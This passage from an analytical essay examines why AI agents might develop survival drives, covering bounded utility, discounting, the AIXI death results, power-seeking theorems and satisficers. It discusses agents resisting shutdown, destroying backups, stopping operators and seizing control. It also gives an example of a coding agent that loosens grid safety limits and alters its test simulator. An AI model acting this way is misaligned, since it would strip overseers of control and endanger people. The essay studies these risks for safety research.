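| 5 | 0.03125% | 0.969 | 0.030 |

The gain from each additional unit shrinks but never reaches zero. Once the remaining risk is small, each one removes about half of what is left. If acquiring units doesn't lower utility, the agent takes every one it can get. If acquiring each unit lowers utility by 0.05, the agent takes the fourth, which adds 0.057, and refuses the fifth, which would add only 0.030.

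How many units the agent buys depends on their price and how well they work. At a price of 0.001 it would buy nine, so a fiftyfold fall in price would little more than double its purchases. Each unit halves the hazard, so a few units leave little risk to remove. Suppose instead that *n* units divide the original hazard by *n* + 1, so that the second unit cuts it from a half to a third of its original value and the third cuts it to a quarter. The agent would then buy three units at a price of 0.05 and 30 at 0.001. An agent with weaker means of protection can therefore take more resources.

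The penalty for building each site must also include harm to others. For example, each backup site might displace a village. Building one lowers the agent's utility by 0.001, and an observer who cared about the villagers would put their loss at 0.5. An agent that counts only its own loss builds nine sites, while one that also counts the villagers' loss builds none, because even the first site's benefit is only 0.240.

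Giving the agent a complete account of such harms may be hard. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer whose true preferences score every outcome between −1 and 1. The agent does not know these preferences exactly, so it maximizes a proxy for them. Because the proxy has a highest-ranked outcome, the agent does not want more of something forever. Marklund and colleagues still prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent will do catastrophically badly by the designer's standards unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the designer's preferences.

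The proxy needs so much information because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Identifying one safe outcome helps little if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of safe alternatives. If any particular outcome is attainable in only one case in a million, the proxy needs about a million times as much information.

In one example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designer could add a penalty for each trick, but would have to know about the trick beforehand.

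The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People's preferences are more regular, since someone who objects to one blackout will probably object to the next. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. How hard it is to specify harm in practice therefore depends on how well an agent can generalize from the cases it has seen, which the theorems do not determine. They do show that bounding utility is not enough protection by itself.

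### How far ahead the agent looks

How much an agent will give up for safety also depends on how much it values future rewards. Designers usually express this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each period of delay.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 in every period it is alive and faces a constant hazard *h*. It gets 1 now. With probability 1 − *h* it reaches the next period, where its prospects are the same as today's but count for γ times as much. Its value *V* therefore satisfies *V* = 1 + γ(1 − *h*)*V*, which gives

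*V* = 1/(1 − γ(1 − *h*)).

Removing a 1 percent hazard raises the agent's value from 50.3 to 100 at γ = 0.99, but only from 9.2 to 10 at γ = 0.9. The patient agent would therefore give up as much as 49.7 units of value to remove the hazard, and the impatient one only about 0.8. Both would remove it if they had to give up nothing, but only the patient agent would if it had to give up 5 units.

In the formula, γ and 1 − *h* appear only as a product, so discounting by 1 percent has the same effect as an extra 1 percent chance of dying in each period. An impatient agent behaves as if it is unlikely to survive long, so it has less reason to remove any one danger.

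Impatience does much less to weaken an agent's resistance to an imminent shutdown. Suppose each agent learns that an operator will switch it off at the end of the current period. The patient agent's value falls from 50.3 to 1, a loss of 98 percent, and the impatient agent's falls from 9.2 to 1, a loss of 89 percent. A low discount factor may therefore keep an agent from preparing for dangers a century away but still leave it with a strong reason to stop an operator who is about to switch it off.

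Discounting matters more when the dangerous action has a higher reward. In another example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a perilous one with a reward of 2. The perilous action has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half as much with each step, starting with the first. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Always taking the perilous action is worth only 2/3, because the chance of still being alive also halves at each step. If the perilous reward were 4 instead of 2, the perilous policy would be worth 4/3 and the agent would choose it. With that same reward of 4 but a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would choose the safe policy, which would be worth 9, over the perilous one, which would be worth about 3.3.

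The same discount factor can give very different horizons in real time, because it applies per step. With γ = 0.99, all future rewards together count for about as much as 100 undiscounted steps. That is five seconds for a robot controller that acts 20 times a second, and a century for an agent that makes one decision a year. A designer who wants a short-sighted agent therefore has to set the horizon in real time and check that longer steps in a later version have not lengthened it.

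### What death scores

So far, the agent has earned a reward for being alive. A homeostatic drive might instead penalize it whenever a variable leaves its set point. Suppose a robot loses one point at each time step for every unit its battery charge is from the ideal, and the charge is off by 0.2 units on average. With γ = 0.99 and no hazard, its expected discounted total is −20. If death scores zero, the robot would do better by dying at once. Even a robot that never left its set point would gain nothing by staying alive.

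Adding 1 to the robot's reward in every period that it lives raises its average reward to 0.8 and its expected total to 80, so death becomes a heavy loss. In a task of fixed length, the extra points would raise the total for every option equally and leave the robot's choices unchanged. They matter here because the robot's actions affect how many periods it lives. Two robots with the same set point, penalties and behaviour at the charger can therefore have opposite preferences about being switched off.

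The designer could instead subtract a fixed amount for dying. In this example, that amount would have to exceed 20, the total of the usual penalties for staying alive. If the battery aged and the average penalty rose to 0.5, the total would rise to 50 and a death penalty of 30 would no longer be enough. The robot would lose its incentive to stay alive when its needs were hardest to meet, whereas hunger makes mice take greater risks for food. A death penalty of a million would avoid this failure, but the robot would then do almost anything to reduce a small risk of dying.

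In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a general version of this result. They studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpreted the shortfall as the probability of death, because an agent that observes nothing more can't act again. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent in effect assigns a 3 percent probability to dying at this step.

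They proved that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. Its designers don't have to specify this zero. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for the agent if its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. A version of the agent that knows the true probabilities in its environment will never take an action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available.

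The paper tentatively suggests using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, without improving itself further. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. One reason is that it would care about certainty as much as a self-preserving agent does. If its operators might restart it from a backup, it would gain by destroying the backup too, and perhaps by stopping the operators.

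Learning can lead an agent to underestimate its risk of death, because it never observes its own death and so everything it observes is consistent with being safe. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that its yearly hazard is 1 percent or zero. After surviving for 100 years, it should assign a probability of about 27 percent to the 1 percent hazard, and after 500 years, less than 1 percent. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero on the path it actually follows, even if the true risk never falls. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An agent of this kind would gradually stop protecting itself against a danger it had survived many times, but would still avoid actions it believed were deadly and had never tried.

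Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should count as death. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. A pessimistic agent would then assume the worst continuation that its reward range allows. If the worst reward is zero, it acts as it would under the death interpretation. In their perilous example, however, the lowest reward is 1. A pessimistic agent would expect to keep receiving 1 after each apparent ending, which makes the perilous policy worth 4/3 while the safe one is still worth 1. It therefore chooses the perilous policy, whereas under the death interpretation it would choose the safe one.

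### The same effect in trained programs

Programmers have met this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Training usually proceeds in episodes, which end when, for example, a simulated robot falls over or finishes its task. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) notes that standard practice is to value everything after the end at zero. This makes the value of ending too low relative to continuing if all rewards are positive, and too high if all are negative. The paper proposes deliberately undervaluing endings, whatever the rewards are. This helps prevent programs from quitting early, but it also gives them a reason to avoid ending.

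Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how the bias affects programs that learn by imitating an expert. In their example, the expert moves from a first position to a second and then to a goal, which ends the episode. The learner gets about 0.3 for the expert's first move, 0.477 for the second and almost nothing for stepping back, which the expert never does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, copying the expert earns about 0.77. A learner that makes the first move, steps back and then makes both of the expert's moves earns about 1.06, so it learns to delay reaching the goal, where the reward stops. When the reward was always negative, learners tended to end the episode as soon as they could.

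*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning programs, includes a pair of tasks that test for them. In both tasks, the program can either leave early or move back and forth between two positions until time runs out. Each step gives a reward of 1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a program with a fixed bias toward staying or leaving does well on one and badly on the other.

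Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by having the program learn a score for the state after an episode ends, instead of automatically assigning it zero. This works less well when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them count as success. For example, a robot might finish its job, break down or be switched off, and all three endings would get the same score.

These programs show that a tendency to keep going can come from a convention for counting reward, without any survival instinct or explicit goal of surviving. They are weaker evidence about resistance to shutdown, because a learner could learn to walk in circles for reward without understanding that an operator might turn it off.

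### An agent that already has the maximum

An agent that received the highest possible reward at every step would have nothing left to gain except more steps. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, argue that a capable reward-seeking agent could put itself in this position. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its inputs before it receives them. An agent that values reward would set the box to give it the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If it expected an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it would start using the box by the time it was two-thirds sure that the box existed.

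Ring and Orseau compare this reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step while its program code remains unchanged and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two behave identically in a simplified case where the reward-seeker knows its environment and the only thing that can happen to its code is replacement by a simple program that sets the reward to zero. The reward-seeker then gets 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also when the survival agent gets 1. Their broader claim that real reward-seekers would come to resemble survival agents rests on an informal argument.

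The survival agent's utility is bounded, since it takes only two values, and the agent looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. But this window moves forward with the agent, so it always has more future survival to protect. Ring and Orseau show that in some environments the agent will stop exploring. If it comes to believe that an action would delete its code for even a single step, it will never try that action again, and so will never find out whether the danger has passed.

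They also consider an agent with a particular goal that is tempted to use the box. It might first look for a safe place to do so by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Hiding and negotiating might be harmless to people, but eliminating threats probably would not be. The agent's choice depends on which option gives it the best chance of being left alone, so the utility function alone does not determine it.

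### A satiable drive beside an unlimited task

Most useful machines would have a job as well as a body to maintain. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 in each period that its battery is in the right range, and 9 for the parcels it sorts in that period, regardless of how many it has already sorted. The battery drive is satiable and terminal, but the robot can never sort enough parcels to satisfy the task.

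With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 1 percent per period, removing the hazard would add about 498 to the robot's value, about 50 from the battery drive and 448 from the parcels. Deleting the battery drive entirely would leave nine-tenths of the robot's reason to protect itself. This remainder is the instrumental drive that Omohundro described in his chess robot, and limiting the terminal drive does not reduce it.

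Satisfying the battery drive can even free resources for the task. While the battery is low, the robot has a reason to spend time at the charger. Once the battery is full, more charging adds nothing, and the robot can use the time to sort parcels, get a faster arm or make sure nobody interrupts its shift. Its total demand for resources therefore depends on the drive with the weakest limit.

The two drives can also favour opposite outcomes. If the battery drive consists only of penalties averaging 0.2 per period, and death scores zero, this drive favours shutdown. Adding a sorting task worth 0.1 per period leaves the robot's total below zero, so it still scores higher by shutting down, but a task worth 0.3 makes the total positive and staying on scores higher. A small change in the reward for sorting could therefore turn a robot that prefers to be switched off into one that avoids it, without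 changing its behaviour at the charger.

Ring and Orseau also describe an agent with only the instrumental drive, a knowledge-seeker that values only what it learns about its environment. It gains nothing from merely continuing to exist. The delusion box is also useless to it, because it learns nothing from inputs it has chosen itself. They still expect it to stop the environment from changing its code, since a damaged agent would learn less. Although they consider it the best-behaved of the agents they studied, the threat of death makes it more timid too.

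Giving the task an end point helps only partly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite computer scientist Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers so that it can settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. One proof would be enough, but until the machine has it, every additional computer makes success more likely. Afterwards it might keep checking the proof, as Bostrom's agent keeps counting its paperclips. If the pink-car AI's utility required the car to stay pink, it would also have to protect the car from rust, theft and repainting.

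The warehouse robot's sorting would also have to be bounded by a fixed number of parcels, a closing time and a limit on how sure the robot must be of finishing. A technician who watched it leave the charger at 80 percent could not tell whether it had any of these bounds, and might find out only by trying to switch it off during a shift.

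## What an agent content with "good enough" is free to do

A maximizer has to take the best option it can find, so a cap on its utility still leaves it pursuing the last fraction of a percent of safety. A threshold satisficer only has to find an option that is good enough. Let *C* be the set of options open to it, *u* its utility function and *t* its threshold. Its acceptable options form the set

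*S* = {*c* in *C* : E[*u*(*c*)] ≥ *t*},

where E[*u*(*c*)] is the expected utility of option *c*. The agent chooses some member of *S*. The definition leaves open which one it chooses, and what it does if *S* is empty.

If survival again has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the threshold is a minimum chance of surviving. In the earlier example, where each backup site halves a hazard of 1 percent a year, an agent with a threshold of 0.75 can stop after two sites, which give it a 77.9 percent chance of lasting a century. But five sites also meet the threshold, at 96.9 percent, and so would fifty, so the satisficer has no reason to refuse the extra safety even though it doesn't need it.

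### The rule for choosing among acceptable options

How safe this agent makes itself therefore also depends on how it chooses among the acceptable options. Suppose it can build at most five sites. If it takes the cheapest acceptable option, it builds two. If it picks at random from the acceptable numbers, it builds 3.5 on average and has an 89 percent chance of surviving. If it picks the acceptable option with the highest expected utility, it builds five, as a maximizer would. Simon's decision maker, who takes the first acceptable option, builds two sites if it counts up from zero and five if it counts down from five.

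If the agent chooses at random among the options that satisfy it, it takes more when more is available. With up to 100 sites available, it would build 51 on average. It would be no harder to satisfy than before, but most of the options that satisfy it would now involve many sites.

The natural remedy seems to be for the agent to take the option with the smallest drawbacks. The effects depend on what it counts as a drawback. If it counts only its own energy use, it may find that stealing two sites takes less energy than building them.

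Lowering the threshold reduces the safety an agent needs, but it also removes some of the agent's reasons for caution. In the earlier example, an AI system had a 95 percent chance of surviving if it cooperated with people and a 60 percent chance if it tried to seize control. A maximizer of survival will cooperate, and so will a satisficer with a threshold of 90 percent, because only cooperation meets that threshold. A satisficer with a threshold of 50 percent may do either, so it might start a conflict that the maximizer would avoid. With a threshold of 97 percent, neither option is good enough, and the system has a reason to look for a safer way to seize control.

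### Whether a satisficer would turn itself into a maximizer

An agent that can rewrite its own program has another way to reach its threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) described an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is an expected utility of nine. It is content once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then stops, whereas an unbounded maximizer would keep making paperclips and a maximizer with a capped utility would keep counting the ones it had. Armstrong saw this as an advantage in theory, but argued that a self-improving satisficer could easily lose it.

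Armstrong compared two agents with the same utility function *U*: a maximizer, which always makes the decision with the highest expected *U*, and a satisficer, which sometimes settles for less. Replacing the satisficer with the maximizer therefore does not lower the expected value of *U*. A satisficer that has found a plan that reaches its threshold could carry out the plan itself, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer handle it. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the rewrite is easier. Armstrong excepted cases in which other agents punish maximizers. Otherwise, he concluded, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have found a very good way to forbid this step.

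Several readers replied that the argument doesn't show that a satisficer would *want* to become a maximizer. If its present plan already reaches the threshold, the change gains it nothing it cares about, so it is indifferent. This reply seems correct, but it offers limited reassurance, because an indifferent agent will still use some rule to choose among acceptable options. An agent that picks whichever option takes the least effort will rewrite itself if that is the easiest one.

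Indifference also disappears when the satisficer expects to fall short. A commenter called BruceyB imagined Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because nine is enough. Her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can raise her expected total to her threshold by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

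The same can happen with survival. Suppose a robot wants at least a 90 percent chance of surviving a flood, and the water is equally likely to rise early or late. If it rises early, the robot has an 80 percent chance whatever it does. If it rises late, the robot will first come to a shelter that gives it a 90 percent chance and then to one where it is certain to survive. A robot that stops at the first shelter has an 85 percent chance overall, and one that goes on to the second has a 90 percent chance. Because the robot may settle for the first shelter when it gets there, it can't secure a 90 percent chance at the outset.

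Another reader pointed out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a complete strategy at the start and keep to it, because she would choose to refuse the nine. Armstrong welcomed the example and concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. That holds when only the best strategy reaches the threshold, as in Sally's case, but one commenter noted that when several reach it, the agent still has to choose among them by its original rule.

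A satisficer could also build a maximizer to help it, without changing its own program. An agent that needs two backup sites might write a simple program that builds as many as it can. Once two sites were standing, the agent would be satisfied and have no reason to switch the program off. Some commenters thought this more likely than the satisficer changing itself. A threshold would therefore have to cover successor agents too, as a time limit would.

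The discussion of Armstrong's post includes an objection to requiring the agent to *remain* above its threshold, a rule meant to make it avoid anything that might endanger its success later. An agent's expected utility can fall only when it learns something, so once it had reached the threshold, it could keep its estimate high by blinding itself or switching itself off. A survival drive would stop it from switching itself off, but if it blinded itself instead, it would judge its own safety poorly.

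### Two meanings of "enough"

Some of the disagreement arose because people meant different things by "satisficer". Armstrong applied the threshold to expected utility. Several commenters wanted to apply it to the outcome instead, for example by giving the agent a utility of 1 if it makes at least nine paperclips and 0 otherwise.

The two versions treat long shots differently. An agent that is content with nine expected paperclips would accept a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the expected number is ten. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine would reject this gamble and make nine paperclips. The same applies to survival. An agent that is content with 50 expected years would be content with either 60 certain years or a gamble that gives it 100 million years with a probability of one in a million and destroys it at once otherwise, because the gamble's expected value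 is 100 years. An agent whose utility stops rising at 50 years would choose the 60 certain years. A threshold on expected utility limits the risk of death only if utility measures survival so that a huge prize can't compensate for near-certain destruction.

Applying the limit to the outcome rules out such gambles, but it produces the capped maximizer of the previous section. In one exchange under Armstrong's post, commenters came to agree that satisficers of the first sort tend to become maximizers and that those of the second sort already are maximizers.

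Another objection is that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined when several options meet the threshold. A maximizer could face the same problem, but it seldom finds two options exactly tied for best, while a satisficer may have thousands of acceptable options at any moment. An agent that needs two backup sites could build them and do nothing else, or it could also dam a river, as long as the dam left its chance of survival above 0.75.

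This objection applies to more than Armstrong's argument, since turning into a maximizer is only one of many things the definition permits. But nothing in the definition makes the agent dangerous, and one commenter suggested that a sufficiently good rule for choosing among acceptable options might make it safe. Another doubted that such a rule would be any easier to write than a safe utility function.

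### Counting goals instead of predicting choices

Even if the behaviour of a single satisficer is undefined, it may be possible to say what satisficers do across many possible goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a theorem of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A 2021 theorem had shown that, for most reward functions, the best policy in certain environments is to stay alive and keep options open, but it covered only agents that choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli showed that this tendency does not require optimal choice.

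They illustrate the theorem with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. He therefore dies in one of the three possible outcomes and survives in the other two.

Suppose his utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, in some order. The six ways to assign these numbers form an **orbit**, the set of all versions of a utility function that differ only in which outcome gets which number. A maximizer goes left only if death has the 10. For each such assignment, swapping death's number with the cherry's sends him right to the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's sends him right to the apple. So the orbit contains at least twice as many assignments that favour survival as assignments that favour death.

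**Retargetability** makes this counting possible. A decision rule has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes *A* to another set *B* if, whenever a setting makes it favour *A*, a rearrangement of that setting makes it favour *B*. If *n* rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same new setting twice, every orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings that favour *B* as settings that favour *A*. In the Pac-Man case, *A* contains only death, *B* contains the two fruits, and *n* is 2.

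The setting can be something other than a utility function. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, Pac-Man receives a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number redirects him, so this rule is retargetable too. A Pac-Man who always goes to the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the setting never affects where he goes.

They proved that a rule is retargetable if its choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options and *B* contains *n* copies of *A*. A copy is made by swapping the labels on outcomes in a way that leaves the agent's full list of options unchanged. The result covers agents that maximize utility, agents that minimize it, agents that choose at random, and quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of their options. It also covers satisficers if they choose at random from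 all the options that reach the threshold.

### The satisficing Pac-Man

With a threshold of 3, outcomes worth 10 or 5 are acceptable and an outcome worth 0 is not. The satisficer therefore always has two acceptable outcomes and picks each with probability one half. The table shows its chance of surviving under each of the six assignments, next to the maximizer's.

| Cherry | Apple | Death | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives |
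|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| | | **Average** | **2/3** | **2/3** |

The satisficer strictly favours survival in two assignments, is evenly split in four and never favours death. The theorem ignores ties and requires only that at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death, so the satisficer meets it. But its tendency towards survival is weaker than that of the maximizer, which favours survival in four assignments and death in two. Turner and Tadepalli state in a caption that two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour survival under each of the rules they tabulate, but for the satisficer the share is one-third.

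Averaged over the orbit, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, as do an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random and one that seeks the lowest utility. Each utility is assigned to each outcome equally often, so any rule that depends only on the utilities chooses each outcome equally often, and Pac-Man is alive in two of the three. Changing the satisficer's threshold doesn't change the average either, as long as at least one outcome remains acceptable. With a threshold of 7, the satisficer matches the maximizer in every row, and with a threshold of 0, it has a two-thirds chance of surviving in every row. The average therefore doesn't measure how strongly any of these agents wants to live.

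A satisficer of Simon's kind, which takes the first acceptable outcome it finds, gives a different result. If Pac-Man considers the ghost first, he dies whenever death is worth at least 3, which is in four of the six assignments, so his average chance of survival is one-third. If he considers the fruits first, he always survives, because at least one of them is always acceptable. The theorem doesn't cover these agents, because their choices depend on the order of search as well as on the utilities. Both have the same threshold as the satisficer in the table, so the rule for choosing among acceptable options affects survival even in the simple case used to illustrate the theorem.

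### From many goals to one survival drive

A designer who deliberately builds a survival drive chooses the agent's utility function rather than drawing it at random from an orbit. If the designer gives death a utility of 0 and the two fruits utilities of 10 and 5, a satisficer with a threshold of 3 always survives. The other five ways of assigning these utilities don't affect its behaviour, even though death has the highest utility in two of them. Predicting what this agent does requires only its utilities, its threshold and its rule for choosing.

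The theorem also doesn't determine how much safety a satisficer will seek. In the backup-site example, two sites give a 77.9 percent chance of life and a 22.1 percent chance of death, while five give 96.9 and 3.1. Swapping the labels "life" and "death" does not turn one pair into the other, so neither option contains a copy of the other. The theorem's condition therefore fails, and the theorem does not narrow the choice that the definition leaves open between two sites and five.

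The result is more useful when nobody knows what goal an agent will end up with, which may happen if the goal comes from training. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a series of deadly rooms. Far more screens can appear at the thousandth step if the player leaves the first room than if it stays, so under most reward functions, an agent that maximizes a reward for the screen at that step will leave the room.

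Whether a trained agent does the same depends on its ability. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so changing its reward could not redirect it. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can fetch a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because keys earn more than swords, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. They speculate that, for most reward functions, advanced algorithms will produce agents that seek power over people.

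They also say their results do not prove that people will build such agents. The results would be no cause for concern if the agent's goals matched human interests, and would not apply if its decisions were not retargetable. They add that an agent trained on a reward may not pursue that reward in new situations.

### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind don't support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He concentrates on the 2021 theorem and says many of his objections should also apply to its successors. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, his earlier working paper, listed the 2022 theorem among those at issue.

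Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that avoids shutdown may likewise stop well short of causing a catastrophe. This matters for satisficers because "survival" in the Pac-Man example means only choosing the right-hand path, and does not measure how much Pac-Man would take from others to stay on it.

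Thorstad also objects to how the 2021 theorem counts outcomes. The theorem treats shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so shutdown offers fewer possibilities than staying on. He replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either the danger has an easy remedy, which is to offer agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument that most agents avoid shutdown loses its basis.

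The same change affects Pac-Man. If four ghosts can kill him and we count each death as a separate outcome, there are four deaths and two fruits. A random chooser then survives one-third of the time instead of two-thirds, even though Pac-Man's wish to live hasn't changed. The count is informative only if the agent's goals could plausibly distinguish between the outcomes we count separately.

Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about a real agent by rearranging its utilities. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would greatly increase the number of rearrangements in which he prefers crime, without making him much more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent agent with a reasonable, though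 imperfect, upbringing would also reliably prefer its own shutdown to the disempowerment of humanity.

This objection seems right about a drive that designers have specified and checked. Whether it holds for a trained agent depends on how far training narrows the range of likely goals, and on which goals tend to result when training goes wrong. Neither counting rearrangements nor Thorstad's comparison with his own upbringing settles those questions.

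### What remains of the argument for survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He finds that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also finds that such agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower people, since a world with fewer independent agents might offer fewer options.

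Gallow also warned that the claim that power is valuable becomes trivial if power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends without any downside. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against both critics. He defines power by the range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He considers an expected-utility maximizer with a random utility function. He assumes that no outcome has a special status in advance, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

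Tarsney proved that such an agent is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first offers all the same lotteries and more. A destroyed agent can't act, so it has only one lottery. A surviving agent could bring about roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and could choose many others, so survival usually gives it more power in this sense. The result applies to more than ties, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will give something up or take some risk to reach it.

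He also proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the other two excellent prefers the first situation, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that finds one outcome excellent and the other two worthless prefers the second, where its expected utility is 3/5 instead of 1/2. So we can't predict which situation an agent is more likely to choose without knowing how hard it is to please.

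Tarsney thinks the prediction is stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any utility function. The prediction is weaker when many agents compete, because seeking power is then risky and requires the agent to give up other things it wants. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

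His proofs assume a maximizer, and the argument for survival changes if the agent is a satisficer. Suppose an agent wants a task finished and puts the chance of that at 90 percent if it stays on and 80 percent if its operators switch it off and give the work to others. A maximizer with no other concerns has a reason to resist, and would accept a risk of up to about 11 percent of ruining the task to keep itself running. A satisficer that is content with any chance of at least 75 percent may let the operators switch it off. But it may also resist, and could accept a risk of ruin of up to about 17 percent. If the operators planned to abandon the task after the shutdown, so that its chance of completion fell to 10 percent, shutdown would no longer be acceptable to the satisficer, and it would have the same reason to resist as the maximizer.

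## Designs meant to keep a survival drive bounded

A threshold alone can leave a satisficer free to resist or accept shutdown. Researchers have proposed several stricter rules. Some limit how much an agent wants or how safe it tries to be, and others keep its actions close to those people already take. One proposal would remove the agent's interest in its own survival.

### Several needs in balance

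Roland Pihlakas, who works on AI safety, proposes giving an agent several homeostatic objectives at once, each with its own target. A simple version of the reward is

*R* = −Σ *wᵢ*(*targetᵢ* − *actualᵢ*)²,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of need *i*. A robot with a battery target of 80 percent loses as much at 90 percent as at 70. This is stricter than a cap, which makes a surplus useless but does not penalize it.

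Squaring the gaps also makes the agent spread its effort. If two needs have equal weight, narrowing a gap from four units to three reduces the penalty from 16 to 9, while closing a gap of one unit reduces it only from 1 to 0, so the agent keeps turning to its most neglected need. Some useful things, such as money or protection against future dangers, have no natural target. For these, Pihlakas uses utility functions that flatten as the quantity grows, so that a tenth wall around a store adds less utility than the first.

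The design bounds the level of each regulated resource. It also limits what the agent will sacrifice, because neglecting its other needs costs it reward. But it does not bound certainty. For one need with target *T* and a level *X* that varies by chance, the expected penalty is

E[(*T* − *X*)²] = (*T* − E[*X*])² + Var(*X*).

An agent whose battery is at the right level on average can therefore still gain by making the level less variable. Rare disasters count heavily, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of an 80-point shortfall has an expected penalty of 6.4, slightly more than the 6.25 for a certain shortfall of 2.5 points. The robot would accept that small permanent shortfall in exchange for a guard on the power line. Harm to its other needs may stop it from adding more guards, but there is no such harm while those needs are all met.

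Pihlakas sees the same danger in safety measures. An agent with too strong a safety objective might use everything within reach to verify that it is safe, so he wants checking to have diminishing returns too. As with the backup sites, diminishing returns stop the agent only if each further check has some downside for it.

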